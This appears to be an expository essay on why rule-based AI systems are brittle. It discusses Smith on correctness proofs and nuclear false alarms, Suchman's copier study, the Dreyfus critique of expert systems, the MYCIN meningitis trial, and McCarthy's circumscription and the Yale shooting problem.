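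A program can be proved correct and still not do what the programmer wanted, because the proof shows only that it meets its specification. Smith imagined a specification for factoring that says, given a number C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that a program meets this specification and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out the number 1, the next version may return −1 and −14, which also meets its specification. Smith thought that computer scientists should call such a proof one of "relative consistency", because it shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He still considered the work useful, since trying to construct a proof forces people to state their model and often exposes mistakes in it.

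His main example of a failure in the second relation was a false warning of nuclear attack. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the warning because international tension was not particularly high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They launched no counter-attack.

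A proof of correctness would probably not have helped, because designers who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification as well as the program. The people at the meeting did better by using facts from outside the radar system, much as the emergency doctors used facts from outside the score. Smith did not say whether the moon's echoes differed from those of missiles in a way the system recorded. The system lacked a rule if they did, and a term, such as the position of the moon, if they did not. Designers could supply either once they knew of the problem. The first attempt to override the fault failed, though, because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

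Another false alarm that Smith mentioned fits the encoding proof even better. An operator mounted a training tape, which simulated a Soviet attack, on a computer that then happened to take over from the main one. Staff briefly took the simulation for a real attack. A good simulation is supposed to produce the same data as an attack, so no rule that used only those data could have told them apart. Other failures have different causes. A third alarm came from a faulty chip that put random digits into the missile count, and Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, pointed to a large collection of computer failures, some of which stem from human carelessness.

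Proofs cannot check the model against the world, but experience can to some extent. Smith gave the example of an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel, and whose force sensors show whether the wheel was where its model placed it. People usually come to trust a program in this way, after it has worked for a long time where they use it. Simulated tests cannot replace this experience, because they use the same sort of model. Smith was especially worried about Star Wars, the planned American missile defence system, which would need about ten million lines of code and could never have a realistic trial.

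Smith suggested slowing nuclear weapons down by treaty rather than replacing the machines with people. Like Davis and his co-authors, he held that people and programs both reason from partial models, so a person with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch should make us as uneasy as a computer would. He accepted that models work better in some fields than in others, and counted blood infections, MYCIN's subject, among the more regular ones. His closing remark that there will always be "another moon-rise" is a version of Claim 1, and a good reason to leave people time to intervene.

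### A photocopier that could not follow its users

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the same Xerox research center as Smith, studied a much less dangerous machine, the copier. Duguid recalls in *On rereading* (2013) that Xerox had a commercial problem because customers could use only three or four of its copiers' many functions, and competitors' machines had those too. Longer instructions tended to overwhelm people. Somebody reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first, a practical case of Winograd's regress. Xerox instead tried an "expert help system", a program that would guide the user through each job.

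Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) describes how the copier's instruction program worked. The user answered on-screen questions about the original document and the copies wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan and displayed the plan's instructions a few at a time. Sensors registered certain changes to the copier, such as a cover closing or paper entering the document handler. To find the next instruction, the program started at the last step of the plan and worked back through the requirements until it reached one that the user had not yet met.

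This worked well when the state of the copier was a good guide to what the user needed. One pair of users decided to repeat a job at a reduced size, with their document still on the glass. The program could not detect the document and had no record of their earlier actions, but because the cover was closed, it skipped the instructions for placing the document and went directly to "Start".

Suchman filmed first-time users of the system. Many worked in pairs, so they explained to each other what they thought was happening. She set out each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reason for the display. The first column contained nearly everything that made the users' behaviour intelligible, including their questions and their attempts to match the instructions to the parts in front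 of them. The program had only the second column to work from, which Suchman compared to viewing the users "through a key-hole".

In one session, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The copier needed all the pages at once, but they loaded only the first. The sensors detected paper in the document handler, as they would have for a correctly loaded one-page document, so the program displayed the instruction to press "Start", and the copier made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked. A person who knew the copier would have recognised the mistake from that question. The screen showed that the copies were complete, which she took as confirmation. She replaced the first page with the second and waited for the copier, while the program was still waiting for her to remove the original. Suchman calls this a garden path, because the early error passes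 unnoticed and is hard to trace later.

The opposite also happened when two users wanted five copies of a bound document, which meant first making a single loose copy of each page. When one sheet came out, they concluded that something had gone wrong, and one asked, "What do we do then?" Nothing had gone wrong, so the program displayed the next instruction with no explanation.

Several pairs of users got caught in a loop. The program displayed an instruction to close the "document cover", a small part inside a larger unit for copying books, but they closed the whole unit. The sensors then registered the same state as before the job began, so the program again displayed the instruction to open the unit. Some users thought this was the next step, and others thought they had opened it incorrectly the first time. Like the chess programs that fail to detect repetition, the help system used only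 the present state and lacked the history that would have revealed the problem.

An engineer could fix much of this. If the program recorded its last few displays, it could recognise the loop and show a picture of the right cover. Suchman accepted that a designer might add a test for the number of pages, but she did not think such tests would change the basic problem. Counting sheets would not reveal whether a single sheet was the whole document. Asking the user might, but the screen already displayed an instruction to load all the pages, and the pair who loaded one page showed no sign of having read the instruction. Her study explains in detail how such failures arise, but it does not measure how common they are or how many would remain after a few rounds of repair.

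She called the program's insensitivity to particular circumstances "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation". It was a resource because one instruction to load "all" the originals could serve every customer, since each customer worked out what "all" meant for their document. The limitation appeared when a customer interpreted "all" differently from the designers.

One pair overcame the difficulty by changing their description of the job. They had finished the loose copy of a bound document and wanted to make two-sided copies from it, but the program kept displaying instructions to prepare the copier for a book. They waited for it to detect that they had already done this, then tried to trick it by opening and closing the unit. Finally, one of them suggested going back to the question asking whether the document was bound and answering "no". "Not anymore," her partner agreed,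 and the program moved on to the right plan. The vocabulary had contained the term they needed from the start. Their first answer was true when they gave it but became false as they worked, and the program could not detect the change.

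## Can what experts know be written down as rules?

The emergency doctors who treated stomach bleeding knew things about their patients that the nine-fact score left out, but a hospital could add many of those facts to its form. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, both at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a problem that a longer form would not solve. Hubert was a philosopher, and Stuart, who sat on the 1985 panel with Winograd and Davis, was a professor of operations research. They held that experts do not normally work from rules at all, so a builder who asks experts for their rules is asking for something they no longer use.

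### Five stages of skill

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, divide the learning of a skill into five stages. They illustrate each one with chess:

1. A novice learns a point value for each type of piece, and rules such as making any exchange that wins more points than it loses.
2. An advanced beginner has seen enough examples to recognise a weakened king's side, though nobody can define one precisely, and can follow a maxim such as attacking it.
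3. A competent player notices more than she can weigh, so she chooses a plan. If she decides to attack the king, she can ignore the weaknesses that the attack creates in her own position.
4. A proficient player, such as a master, sees at once that she should attack but still has to calculate how.
5. An expert, such as a grandmaster, sees the move itself.

A novice applies rules to simple features, much as a program does. To progress further, the player must care about success and failure, and this involvement gradually replaces the rules with direct responses to kinds of position. The brothers cite an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 such kinds.

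Stuart Dreyfus tested whether a strong chess player needs conscious analysis to play well. He had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that a strong player needs little conscious analysis to play well at that speed, but the test involved only one player and could not show what his brain was doing outside his awareness.

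Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus concluded that an expert who has to state rules falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner. They argued that a program can apply these rules faster and more accurately than any beginner, but will be "at best competent".

### The prediction and the early record

In *Mindless Machines* (1984), Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that expert systems are never as good as experts, and that no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass them. Builders can test this. If their five-stage model of skill is right, the prediction should hold wherever people move from reasoning to recognition, which the brothers thought happened in most skilled work.

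Their best evidence came from INTERNIST-I, the program for general medical diagnosis. Researchers gave it and two groups of physicians the laboratory results of 19 patients, for whom pathologists later confirmed 43 diagnoses. The program missed 18 of these diagnoses, a team of hospital clinicians missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8. The program did almost as well as the clinicians but much worse than the experts, as the brothers would expect.

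Their other cases are less clear. Arthur Samuel began a checkers program in 1947 using rules of thumb from master players, and after 35 years it could beat any amateur but not the champions. Prospector, a program for finding minerals, correctly mapped the undrilled parts of a known molybdenum field, but the metal lay too deep to be worth mining. This result is weak evidence about expertise because the article gives no geologists' predictions for the same ground.

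On chess, the brothers cited David Levy, an international master who beat the reigning computer champion four games to none in 1984. Levy said afterwards that it would take much longer than he had thought for a program to beat the human world champion, and advised programmers to study how masters think. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though its builders had followed little of that advice. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula whose features the builders had chosen.

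Deep Blue does not contradict the 1984 prediction as worded, since most of the program's strength came from calculation, not from rules supplied by grandmasters. But it beat the best grandmaster without having a grandmaster's intuition, and chess was the brothers' main example of a skill that experts come to perform by recognition.

### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN is a fairer test because its rules did come from experts. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's choice of drugs for meningitis with that of physicians. An earlier trial on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program, so this time the researchers hid the source of the advice.

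A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the hospital's physicians had given, making ten prescriptions per case. None of the human prescribers came from the MYCIN project, and they could use textbooks and take as long as they liked.

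The judges were eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on treating meningitis. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. Each judge first wrote his or her own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable infection went uncovered |
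|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's own physicians | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, this is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed as well as the specialists but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

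Rules helped in a case of tuberculous meningitis. Half of the ten prescribers, including two of the faculty specialists, gave drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or gave none at all. One subtle clue was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission. Yu and colleagues pointed out that a physician has to think of a disease to recognise it, whereas a rare disease stays in the program once somebody has entered it. Specialists can fail to recognise rare diseases because they have seen few cases.

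All ten patients in the trial had infectious meningitis, which was within MYCIN's field. The selection rules required at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous case, but the trial included nobody like McCarthy's cholera patient. It therefore tested MYCIN's expertise within its field and did not test its brittleness at the edge of that field.

### How the Dreyfuses could answer

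The Dreyfus brothers accepted that programs such as MYCIN perform impressively in their narrow areas. In his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Hubert Dreyfus (1998) explained that MYCIN succeeded only because its area is circumscribed and needs no common sense. This agrees with McCarthy's explanation of the cholera case and with Winograd's point about narrow domains. It differs, though, from the account based on the five stages, which are meant to apply even to a field as narrow as chess. If narrowness is enough for a program to match specialists, the obstacle elsewhere may be the breadth of what experts know more than their intuitive use of it. INTERNIST-I's poor result fits that reading too, because the program had to cover general medicine.

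A second possible answer is that the prediction was about "those experts", and MYCIN was not compared with the experts who had supplied its rules. This is true but a weak answer, because three of the Stanford specialists were qualified to serve as judges and so were experts by any ordinary standard. MYCIN's builders had also added information from published case series and hundreds of hospital records, and a program that combines several sources may do better than any one of them.

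The written summaries are a more serious problem, because somebody had already examined the patients and decided which findings to record. The blog post *real doctoring more about perception* (2017) similarly complains that MYCIN had excellent book-learning but could not talk with patients or examine test results. If a specialist's skill lies partly in what she notices at the bedside, the trial tested the human prescribers without that part of their skill.

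The hospital's physicians had seen the patients, and they did no better than MYCIN. But they may not have been specialists, and the judges had only the summaries. The physicians also tended to prescribe widely. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Settling the point would have required a trial with specialists at the bedside.

By 1992 the brothers had qualified their prediction. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) wrote that even the most complicated expert systems fall short of true experts in fields where people can verify the quality of performance. Arguably, meningitis treatment was not such a field, since the judges often disagreed. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin, as four of the judges did, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated its choice unacceptable.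 The trial also checked, more objectively, whether the drugs would work against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. MYCIN passed in all ten cases, as did three of the five specialists. This measure could not have revealed a superior expert, because no prescriber could have scored higher, but it gives no sign that MYCIN fell short of the specialists.

### Is unspoken knowledge only hard to get?

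Edward Feigenbaum promoted expert systems and developed DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules. He had a different explanation for why experts can't say what they know. People first learn to tie their shoes by thinking about each step, and later do it without thinking. Feigenbaum said this knowledge had been "compiled", as when a computer translates a readable program into a faster form that people can't easily read. On this view, experts still use the rules without thinking about them, and the system's builder has to recover them.

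The Dreyfuses replied by citing Feigenbaum's own experience. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert usually said that it was true, but that anyone who saw enough patients or rocks would find that it wasn't true after all. Feigenbaum worried that knowledge would then turn into "ten thousand special cases", which the Dreyfuses thought was exactly what expertise is.

But an expert who cannot state a rule can still recognise a wrong answer, and the expert's objections show the builder where the rules need to change. An expert's intuition can therefore shape a program without the expert having to describe it. The Dreyfuses' argument applies best to a builder who interviews an expert once and programs the replies.

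According to Bobrow and colleagues, R1's builders added roughly 2,500 rules to the prototype. Nearly half refined what it already did, and most of the others dealt with new kinds of computer or new tasks. The refinements alone outnumbered the prototype's original rules. The builders had evidently missed much of what configuring a computer requires in their first round of questions, but they were able to write it down later. PUFF, a smaller program that interprets lung-function tests, used 55 rules that no medical textbook of the time recorded.

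Sometimes knowledge is hard to collect because no single person has it. Bobrow and colleagues described Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers. Some engineers could produce plausible designs but not analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' work. The builders worked with an expert of each kind. In one test, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate their source and proposed a design without those flaws.

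Pride also gives a reason not to expect the list to be complete. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they designed it as an assistant that prompts the engineer for guidance when it has no more advice to offer. R1 and Pride both dealt with manufactured parts, and engineers can test whether a part fits. Corrections are harder to collect where nobody finds out for years whether a decision was right, or where experts disagree about what "right" means.

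Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) raises a further doubt about what builders obtain this way. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Dreyfus called it a mistake to assume that the rules people appeal to when something goes wrong, or when a situation is new to them, also produce skilled behaviour when all goes well. An expert who explains an odd case may be constructing a reason on the spot. This is a good objection to Feigenbaum's theory of the mind, but it matters less to a builder, who needs rules that give good answers whether or not they match how the expert thinks.

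### Actions that people perform the same way each time

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, agreed that computers lack something but disagreed with Hubert Dreyfus about where their limits lie. *Embedded or embodied?*, his review of Dreyfus's book, objects to a sharp division between formal knowledge, which computers can have, and informal knowledge, which they cannot. Collins argues that science and mathematics are social activities too, and that Dreyfus should have analysed them as he analysed everyday life.

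In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided actions differently. People perform some actions, such as working out a sum, the same way each time, or would be content to. A machine can take these over by reproducing the behaviour. Other actions require different behaviour on different occasions, and only someone who understands the society can tell which behaviour is right.

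Gift-giving belongs to the second kind. Dreyfus relates that in the society Bourdieu studied, a person who receives a gift should give something in return, but handing back an identical object at once is an insult. Judging how different the return gift should be, and how long to wait, takes a sense of style. A program that followed the rule "return a gift of equal value" could cause offence by immediately returning an identical object.

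This view is narrower than the Dreyfuses' because it makes a machine's success depend on the task rather than on how experts feel while doing it. A grandmaster plays by intuition, but whether a move wins depends only on the position, so a machine can find winning moves by other means. A parent playing chess with a child may need to lose on purpose now and then without the child noticing, and the rules of chess don't cover how to do that. By the same test, MYCIN is well suited to choosing a drug for a fully described infection, but not to deciding how to bring up a dangerous treatment with a frightened family.

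A job often mixes both kinds of action, and it may not be obvious which is which until a case goes wrong. A clerk who checks whether two people live at the same address seems to be doing the same thing each time, but to check whether they live together as a couple, she has to understand how couples live.

Collins also thought Dreyfus had overlooked how much users contribute to what computers appear to do. For example, a calculator converts a height of 5 feet 9 inches to 175.26 centimetres, and the user writes down 175, because nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre. Users make such repairs so easily that they tend to credit the machine with the result. Suchman's copier users made the same kind of repair when they worked out what "all" the originals meant for their own document.

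A system can look less brittle than it is when its users correct its mistakes without reporting them. If a physician reads MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient and also orders the fluids it left out, the hospital may record the case as a success for the program.

### From how experts think to what programs can do

The dispute over expertise involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that experts do not consciously use rules, that no rules describe what they do, and that no rule-based system can match their results.

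Kaplan's game supports the claim about conscious rules, at least for fast chess, and Feigenbaum could accept it, since compiled knowledge is by definition no longer conscious. Rules could still describe what experts do even if experts do not follow them, just as astronomers' equations predict the path of a planet although the planet does not calculate anything.

In their 1992 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that no rules describe expert behaviour. They proposed that long experience changes an expert's brain in ways that nobody can describe as facts and rules about the field. They thought the view that experts follow hidden rules was very implausible, partly because experts respond so quickly and easily, but they granted that it is "not provably mistaken".

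With a fixed vocabulary for describing cases, rules can always capture an expert's choices in a trivial sense, because a builder could in principle list every possible description next to what the expert would do. For MYCIN's 65 parameters this list would be far too long to write, so the practical question is whether a much shorter set of rules comes close enough. The MYCIN trial suggests that a few hundred rules came close enough for meningitis.

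Even if no short set of rules describes how experts decide, a program may get equally good results in a different way. Deep Blue relied on search, while Kasparov relied on recognition, and MYCIN checked systematically for tuberculosis, which some specialists did not think of. To conclude that a lack of conscious rules limits a program's results, the Dreyfuses need two more premises. The first is that good results depend on knowledge that experts cannot state. The second is that nothing else, such as search, thoroughness or the combined advice of several experts, can make up for the lack of that knowledge. They supported these premises mainly with the record of programs up to the 1980s, but Deep Blue and the MYCIN trial are both evidence that the premises do not hold in general.

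The premises may still hold for particular tasks. The brothers observed that drivers learn to judge an engine by its sound, which words cannot adequately capture. If a mechanic's diagnosis depends on such a sound and the program's vocabulary has no term for it, better rules cannot bring the error below the limit for fixed vocabularies. A researcher can measure how much the missing information matters by giving experts only the program's description of each case and seeing how far their performance falls.

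Experts can also have real unstated knowledge and still be less accurate than a simple rule. The emergency doctors knew more than the bleeding score recorded, but a simple rule based on the score would have been right more often than they were.

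## Can logic handle exceptions that nobody listed?

Feigenbaum's experts kept finding exceptions to the rules he suggested, so a builder may have to write a rule without being able to list all its exceptions. McCarthy named this the qualification problem, and his example was a rule for crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit together, and however many conditions the rule lists, someone can think of another.

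In his 1980 paper on the problem, McCarthy used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to show how hard it is to finish such a list. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined posing the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If you show him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. The wording of the puzzle excludes none of this. McCarthy thought adding the exclusions would be cheating, because people solve the puzzle without them.

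### Why deduction gets stuck

In ordinary logic, a builder can write the boat rule in a short or a long form. The short form is that every boat can cross the river, which is false of a boat with a broken oar. If the program also contains the fact that this boat cannot cross, it contains a contradiction, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The long form is that a boat can cross if it has oars, does not leak, is safe from sea monsters, and so on. This may be true, but the program can use it only after proving every condition, and it has no information about sea monsters, so it reaches no conclusion even about a perfectly good boat.

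Adding premises cannot solve this. *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another part of McCarthy's paper, explains that a proof remains a proof when premises are added. If a program can prove from its present facts that the boat can cross, it can still prove this after learning that an oar is broken. To withdraw the conclusion, it needs nonmonotonic reasoning, which McCarthy also hoped would handle Winograd's examples.

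McCarthy wanted to extend logic in this way rather than abandon it, because a fact in logic can serve many purposes. His example in *Common Sense Knowledge* is that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid one, or explain one. By contrast, a rule of MYCIN's type ties a fact to one procedure.

### Crossing the river by default

McCarthy's remedy adds the term "abnormal" to the vocabulary. For a boat b, the builder can then write:

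1. b is a boat.
2. A boat that is not abnormal can cross the river.
3. A boat with a broken oar is abnormal.

Deduction alone still does not show that b can cross, because b might be abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it to be.

Three things about b are open: whether it has a broken oar, whether it is abnormal and whether it can cross. Of the eight combinations, five satisfy the rules. In four of these b is abnormal, and in the fifth it has no broken oar, is not abnormal and can cross. Circumscription discards a combination if the rules permit another that removes something from the set of abnormal things and adds nothing to it. Only the fifth combination remains, so the program concludes that b can cross.

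Now suppose the program learns that b has a broken oar. Only two combinations remain, and b is abnormal in both but can cross in only one, so the program withdraws its conclusion that b can cross. It concludes that b cannot cross only if the builder adds a rule to that effect.

To account for leaks, the builder adds the line "a boat with a leak is abnormal" and leaves the first three lines, including the general rule, unchanged. A legislature may similarly put an exception to a statute in a separate section.

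The calculation has to let the other facts vary while it minimises abnormality. If it held fixed whether b has a broken oar, it could not rule out the combinations in which an oar is broken. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, preferred to let everything else vary as a standard policy, so that a program's conclusions would depend only on the facts it took into account.

Raymond Reiter published a different method in the same year as McCarthy's paper. In his default logic, the boat rule is:

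Boat(x) : not Abnormal(x) / CanCross(x)

If the program's knowledge base contains or implies the first part and is consistent with the second, the program may conclude the third. The knowledge base contains the fact that b is a boat and nothing that makes b abnormal, so the program concludes that b can cross. Once we add the fact that the oar is broken, line 3 makes b abnormal, the consistency test fails, and the default no longer applies.

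The consistency test is circular, because its result depends on all the program's conclusions, including those it has yet to draw by default. Reiter's definition handles this by guessing and checking. One guesses a complete set of conclusions, then derives everything again from the start, using the guessed set for the consistency tests. If the derivation reproduces the same set, that set is called an extension.

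Some collections of defaults have several extensions. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both. He is a pacifist in one extension and not in another, which seems reasonable, since the two rules give no reason to prefer either conclusion. But suppose boats normally can cross the river, and boats normally cannot cross it in a flood. People apply the second rule during a flood, whereas plain default logic again gives two extensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) explains that builders need a version with priorities among defaults, which can complicate the theory considerably. Adding an exception is therefore not always as simple as adding the line about leaks.

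McCarthy rejected the suggestion that probabilities could replace defaults here. People settle on the normal picture of the river before they think of sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to attach probabilities to. He was right that somebody has to choose the possibilities first, but after that, probabilities often work better than defaults, and by the end of the 1980s they were clearly preferable in many applications.

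### The gun that unloads itself

A program that makes plans also has to infer which facts stay true when an event occurs. If John wakes up and eats breakfast, he is still awake, but in ordinary logic this does not follow unless someone has stated that eating breakfast does not put people to sleep. With 20 kinds of event and 100 facts, a builder might need almost 2,000 such statements. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem in 1969. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied his new term "abnormal" to the problem with the rule that a fact stays true through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

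Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea at Yale University on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who is alive at the start. Their axioms are that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them and is abnormal with respect to their staying alive, and that normal facts persist. The axioms mention nothing abnormal about waiting. Everyone expects the person to die, but circumscription leaves two possible courses of events:

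| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends a life |
| Unwanted | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive | The gun unloads during the wait |

Every course of events must contain an abnormality. If the gun is still loaded when it is fired, the abnormality is the victim's death, and if not, it is the gun's becoming unloaded during the wait. Neither abnormality includes the other, so circumscription keeps both courses. The program can conclude only what is true in both, that the victim ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's logic, in a third logic that McDermott had helped create, and with a different notation for time.

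MYCIN went wrong with the cholera patient because it lacked knowledge. In the shooting story, the vocabulary has every term it needs and the builder has connected every exception to abnormality, but the reasoning still fails because minimising abnormality takes no account of the direction of time. If you work forward from the loading, you assume that the gun stays loaded and derive the death. But you can also assume that the person survives the shot and work backward to derive that the gun unloaded itself.

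McCarthy's colleague Vladimir Lifschitz had found a similar fault in a story about toy blocks. A robot tries to put block A on block B and then block B on block C. It cannot move a block that has something on top, so people expect the first move to succeed and the second to fail. Circumscription also allows the first move to fail for no reason, which lets the second succeed. McCarthy pointed out that swapping the two moves leaves the logical content of the axioms unchanged. So no method based only on which outcomes satisfy the axioms can single out the expected one. The builder has to add information about which event is the reason for the other.

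Researchers found several ways to add a preference among possible courses of events. Yoav Shoham's logic prefers those in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, so it discards the course in which the gun becomes unloaded before the shot. Lifschitz revised circumscription so that a builder could state priorities of this kind in a formula. McCarthy was willing to accept time-based priorities only as a temporary measure, because people also reason from the present to the past. If you come back to find your parked car gone, a preference for late abnormalities implies that it vanished just before you arrived.

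Later causal theories minimise changes that have no cause. Waiting does not cause a gun to unload, so these theories rule out the unwanted course of events. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, proposed instead that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. In Baker's version, the axioms guarantee that a situation exists for every combination of facts, even those that never occur in the story. Firing a loaded gun at a living person is then abnormal whether or not anyone in the story does it. The method rejects a gun that unloads itself because this would add a second abnormality without removing the first.

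Hanks and McDermott already knew of Shoham's and Lifschitz's repairs and were not satisfied. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple principle was supposed to suit every problem. In the repaired versions, they argued, the builder first decides on other grounds which conclusions are right and then finds a preference that produces them. Even the right preference depends on the story. If several years pass between the waiting and the shot, it is more reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded, but that assumption comes from knowledge about guns rather than from logic. The objection applies less to causal theories, which use one principle for many stories. Researchers now test such theories on a set of standard scenarios, such as the Stolen Car and the Stuffy Room. This is a better test than a single story, but people already agree on the right answers to these scenarios,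 and a builder facing a new kind of case cannot count on such agreement.

### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI, but in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (Computational Intelligence, 1987) he turned against the plan of expressing people's knowledge in logic before writing programs. He complained that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". He considered six defences of the plan, including nonmonotonic logic, and found none adequate.

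*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a draft from McCarthy's files, replies that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully carry out as deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may see from a picture that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Mathematicians turned that insight into a deduction, but only after long work on foundations. The draft is optimistic that common sense will follow the same path. Yet the qualification problem comes first in its opening list of difficulties for the logic approach, so McCarthy's side still counted the problem as open six years after the paper on circumscription.

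McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) reports that his group solved the shooting problem within months, using two new formalisms. McCarthy expected McDermott to find harder problems if he tried, and added, "We logicists will keep at it". The quick repair is good evidence that researchers can fix a fault in a logic once somebody has found it, but it does not show that the logic will draw the right conclusion from the next story.

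McCarthy, logic's best-known advocate, also made a concession that matters more for brittleness. He wrote that within a model of a situation, a program can do something very like proving that a plan will work, but that judging whether the model fits the world well enough takes other kinds of reasoning as well as deduction. Smith had pointed to the same gap between model and world a year earlier.

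Jon Doyle, who had developed a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, mostly agreed with the critique. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) described defaults as preferences for making certain assumptions, and argued that beliefs alone do not determine which inferences are sensible. For example, you might row a boat across a warm pond without inspecting it, but inspect it before taking children across a cold river. Your information about the boat is the same, but a wrong assumption would be far more dangerous on the river. The boat rule, in McCarthy's form or in Reiter's, does not account for that danger.

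Carl Hewitt of MIT thought McDermott had missed the worst difficulty, conflicting knowledge. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) gave the example of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. One model of the plant may imply that it is safe on a given day, and another that it is not. Logic is useful inside each model but cannot settle the disagreement, and Hewitt held that nonmonotonic logics cannot either. He proposed debate and negotiation, with a record of how the decision was made. A builder could give one model priority, but would need a reason from outside both models.

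### Three boats

Suppose a program applies the boat rule using a log of facts about each boat. The first boat's log lists a broken oar, so the program does not conclude that the boat can cross.

The second is a wooden boat that has been out of the water since spring. Its planks have dried and shrunk, so it will leak when launched. The log records how long it has been ashore, but no rule connects that with abnormality, so the program concludes that the boat can cross. The builder can add the missing rule in one line once somebody points out the problem.

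Worms have eaten into the hull of the third boat, but the log has no entry for worms. The log therefore describes this boat the same way as a sound one, and the program must treat the two alike whatever logic it uses, by the proof about fixed vocabularies. Logic is little help in choosing the missing term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports no systematic account of how to choose the facts that a formal theory should track, and compares the choice to picking variables for a statistical model.

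Defaults also change how the program fails on the second and third boats. A program that had to prove every condition would have given no answer. With the default, it gives a wrong answer without qualification, because it assumes that a boat with no known defect has no defect. McCarthy recognised this risk. He called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles but "a rule of conjecture" in life, and suggested that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan. But the default rule does not indicate which facts to look for, so nothing would lead the program to check for worms.

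The conjecture is safe where somebody keeps a complete list. If an airline database contains no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, a program can answer that there is none. Nobody keeps such a list of the ways a boat can fail, but the program's builder can still measure how often the conjecture is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 boats in 1,000 are unfit and the rules catch 45 of them. The program then approves 955 boats and is wrong about 5 of them, or roughly one in 190, which may be good enough for a boating lake.

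The term "abnormal" can also cover an unspecified fault. McCarthy wanted programs to reason about "something wrong with the boat" as a thing, and he challenged sceptics to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without treating it that way. A ferryman who distrusts the third boat but cannot explain why could report that it is abnormal, and the program would withhold its conclusion. But the ferryman has to be there and notice that something is wrong, and his report does not help the program decide what to do instead.

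Defaults therefore answer part of Claim 1, that no finite set of rules is sure to cover an open domain. With defaults, rules can give usable answers even when nobody has listed all the exceptions, so the endless list of conditions does not by itself make rule-based systems fail. Defaults still do not guarantee that the rules cover the domain, and the worm-eaten boat shows that they do not address Claim 2, about fixed vocabularies. They affect Claim 3 only indirectly, by making a representation easier to extend.

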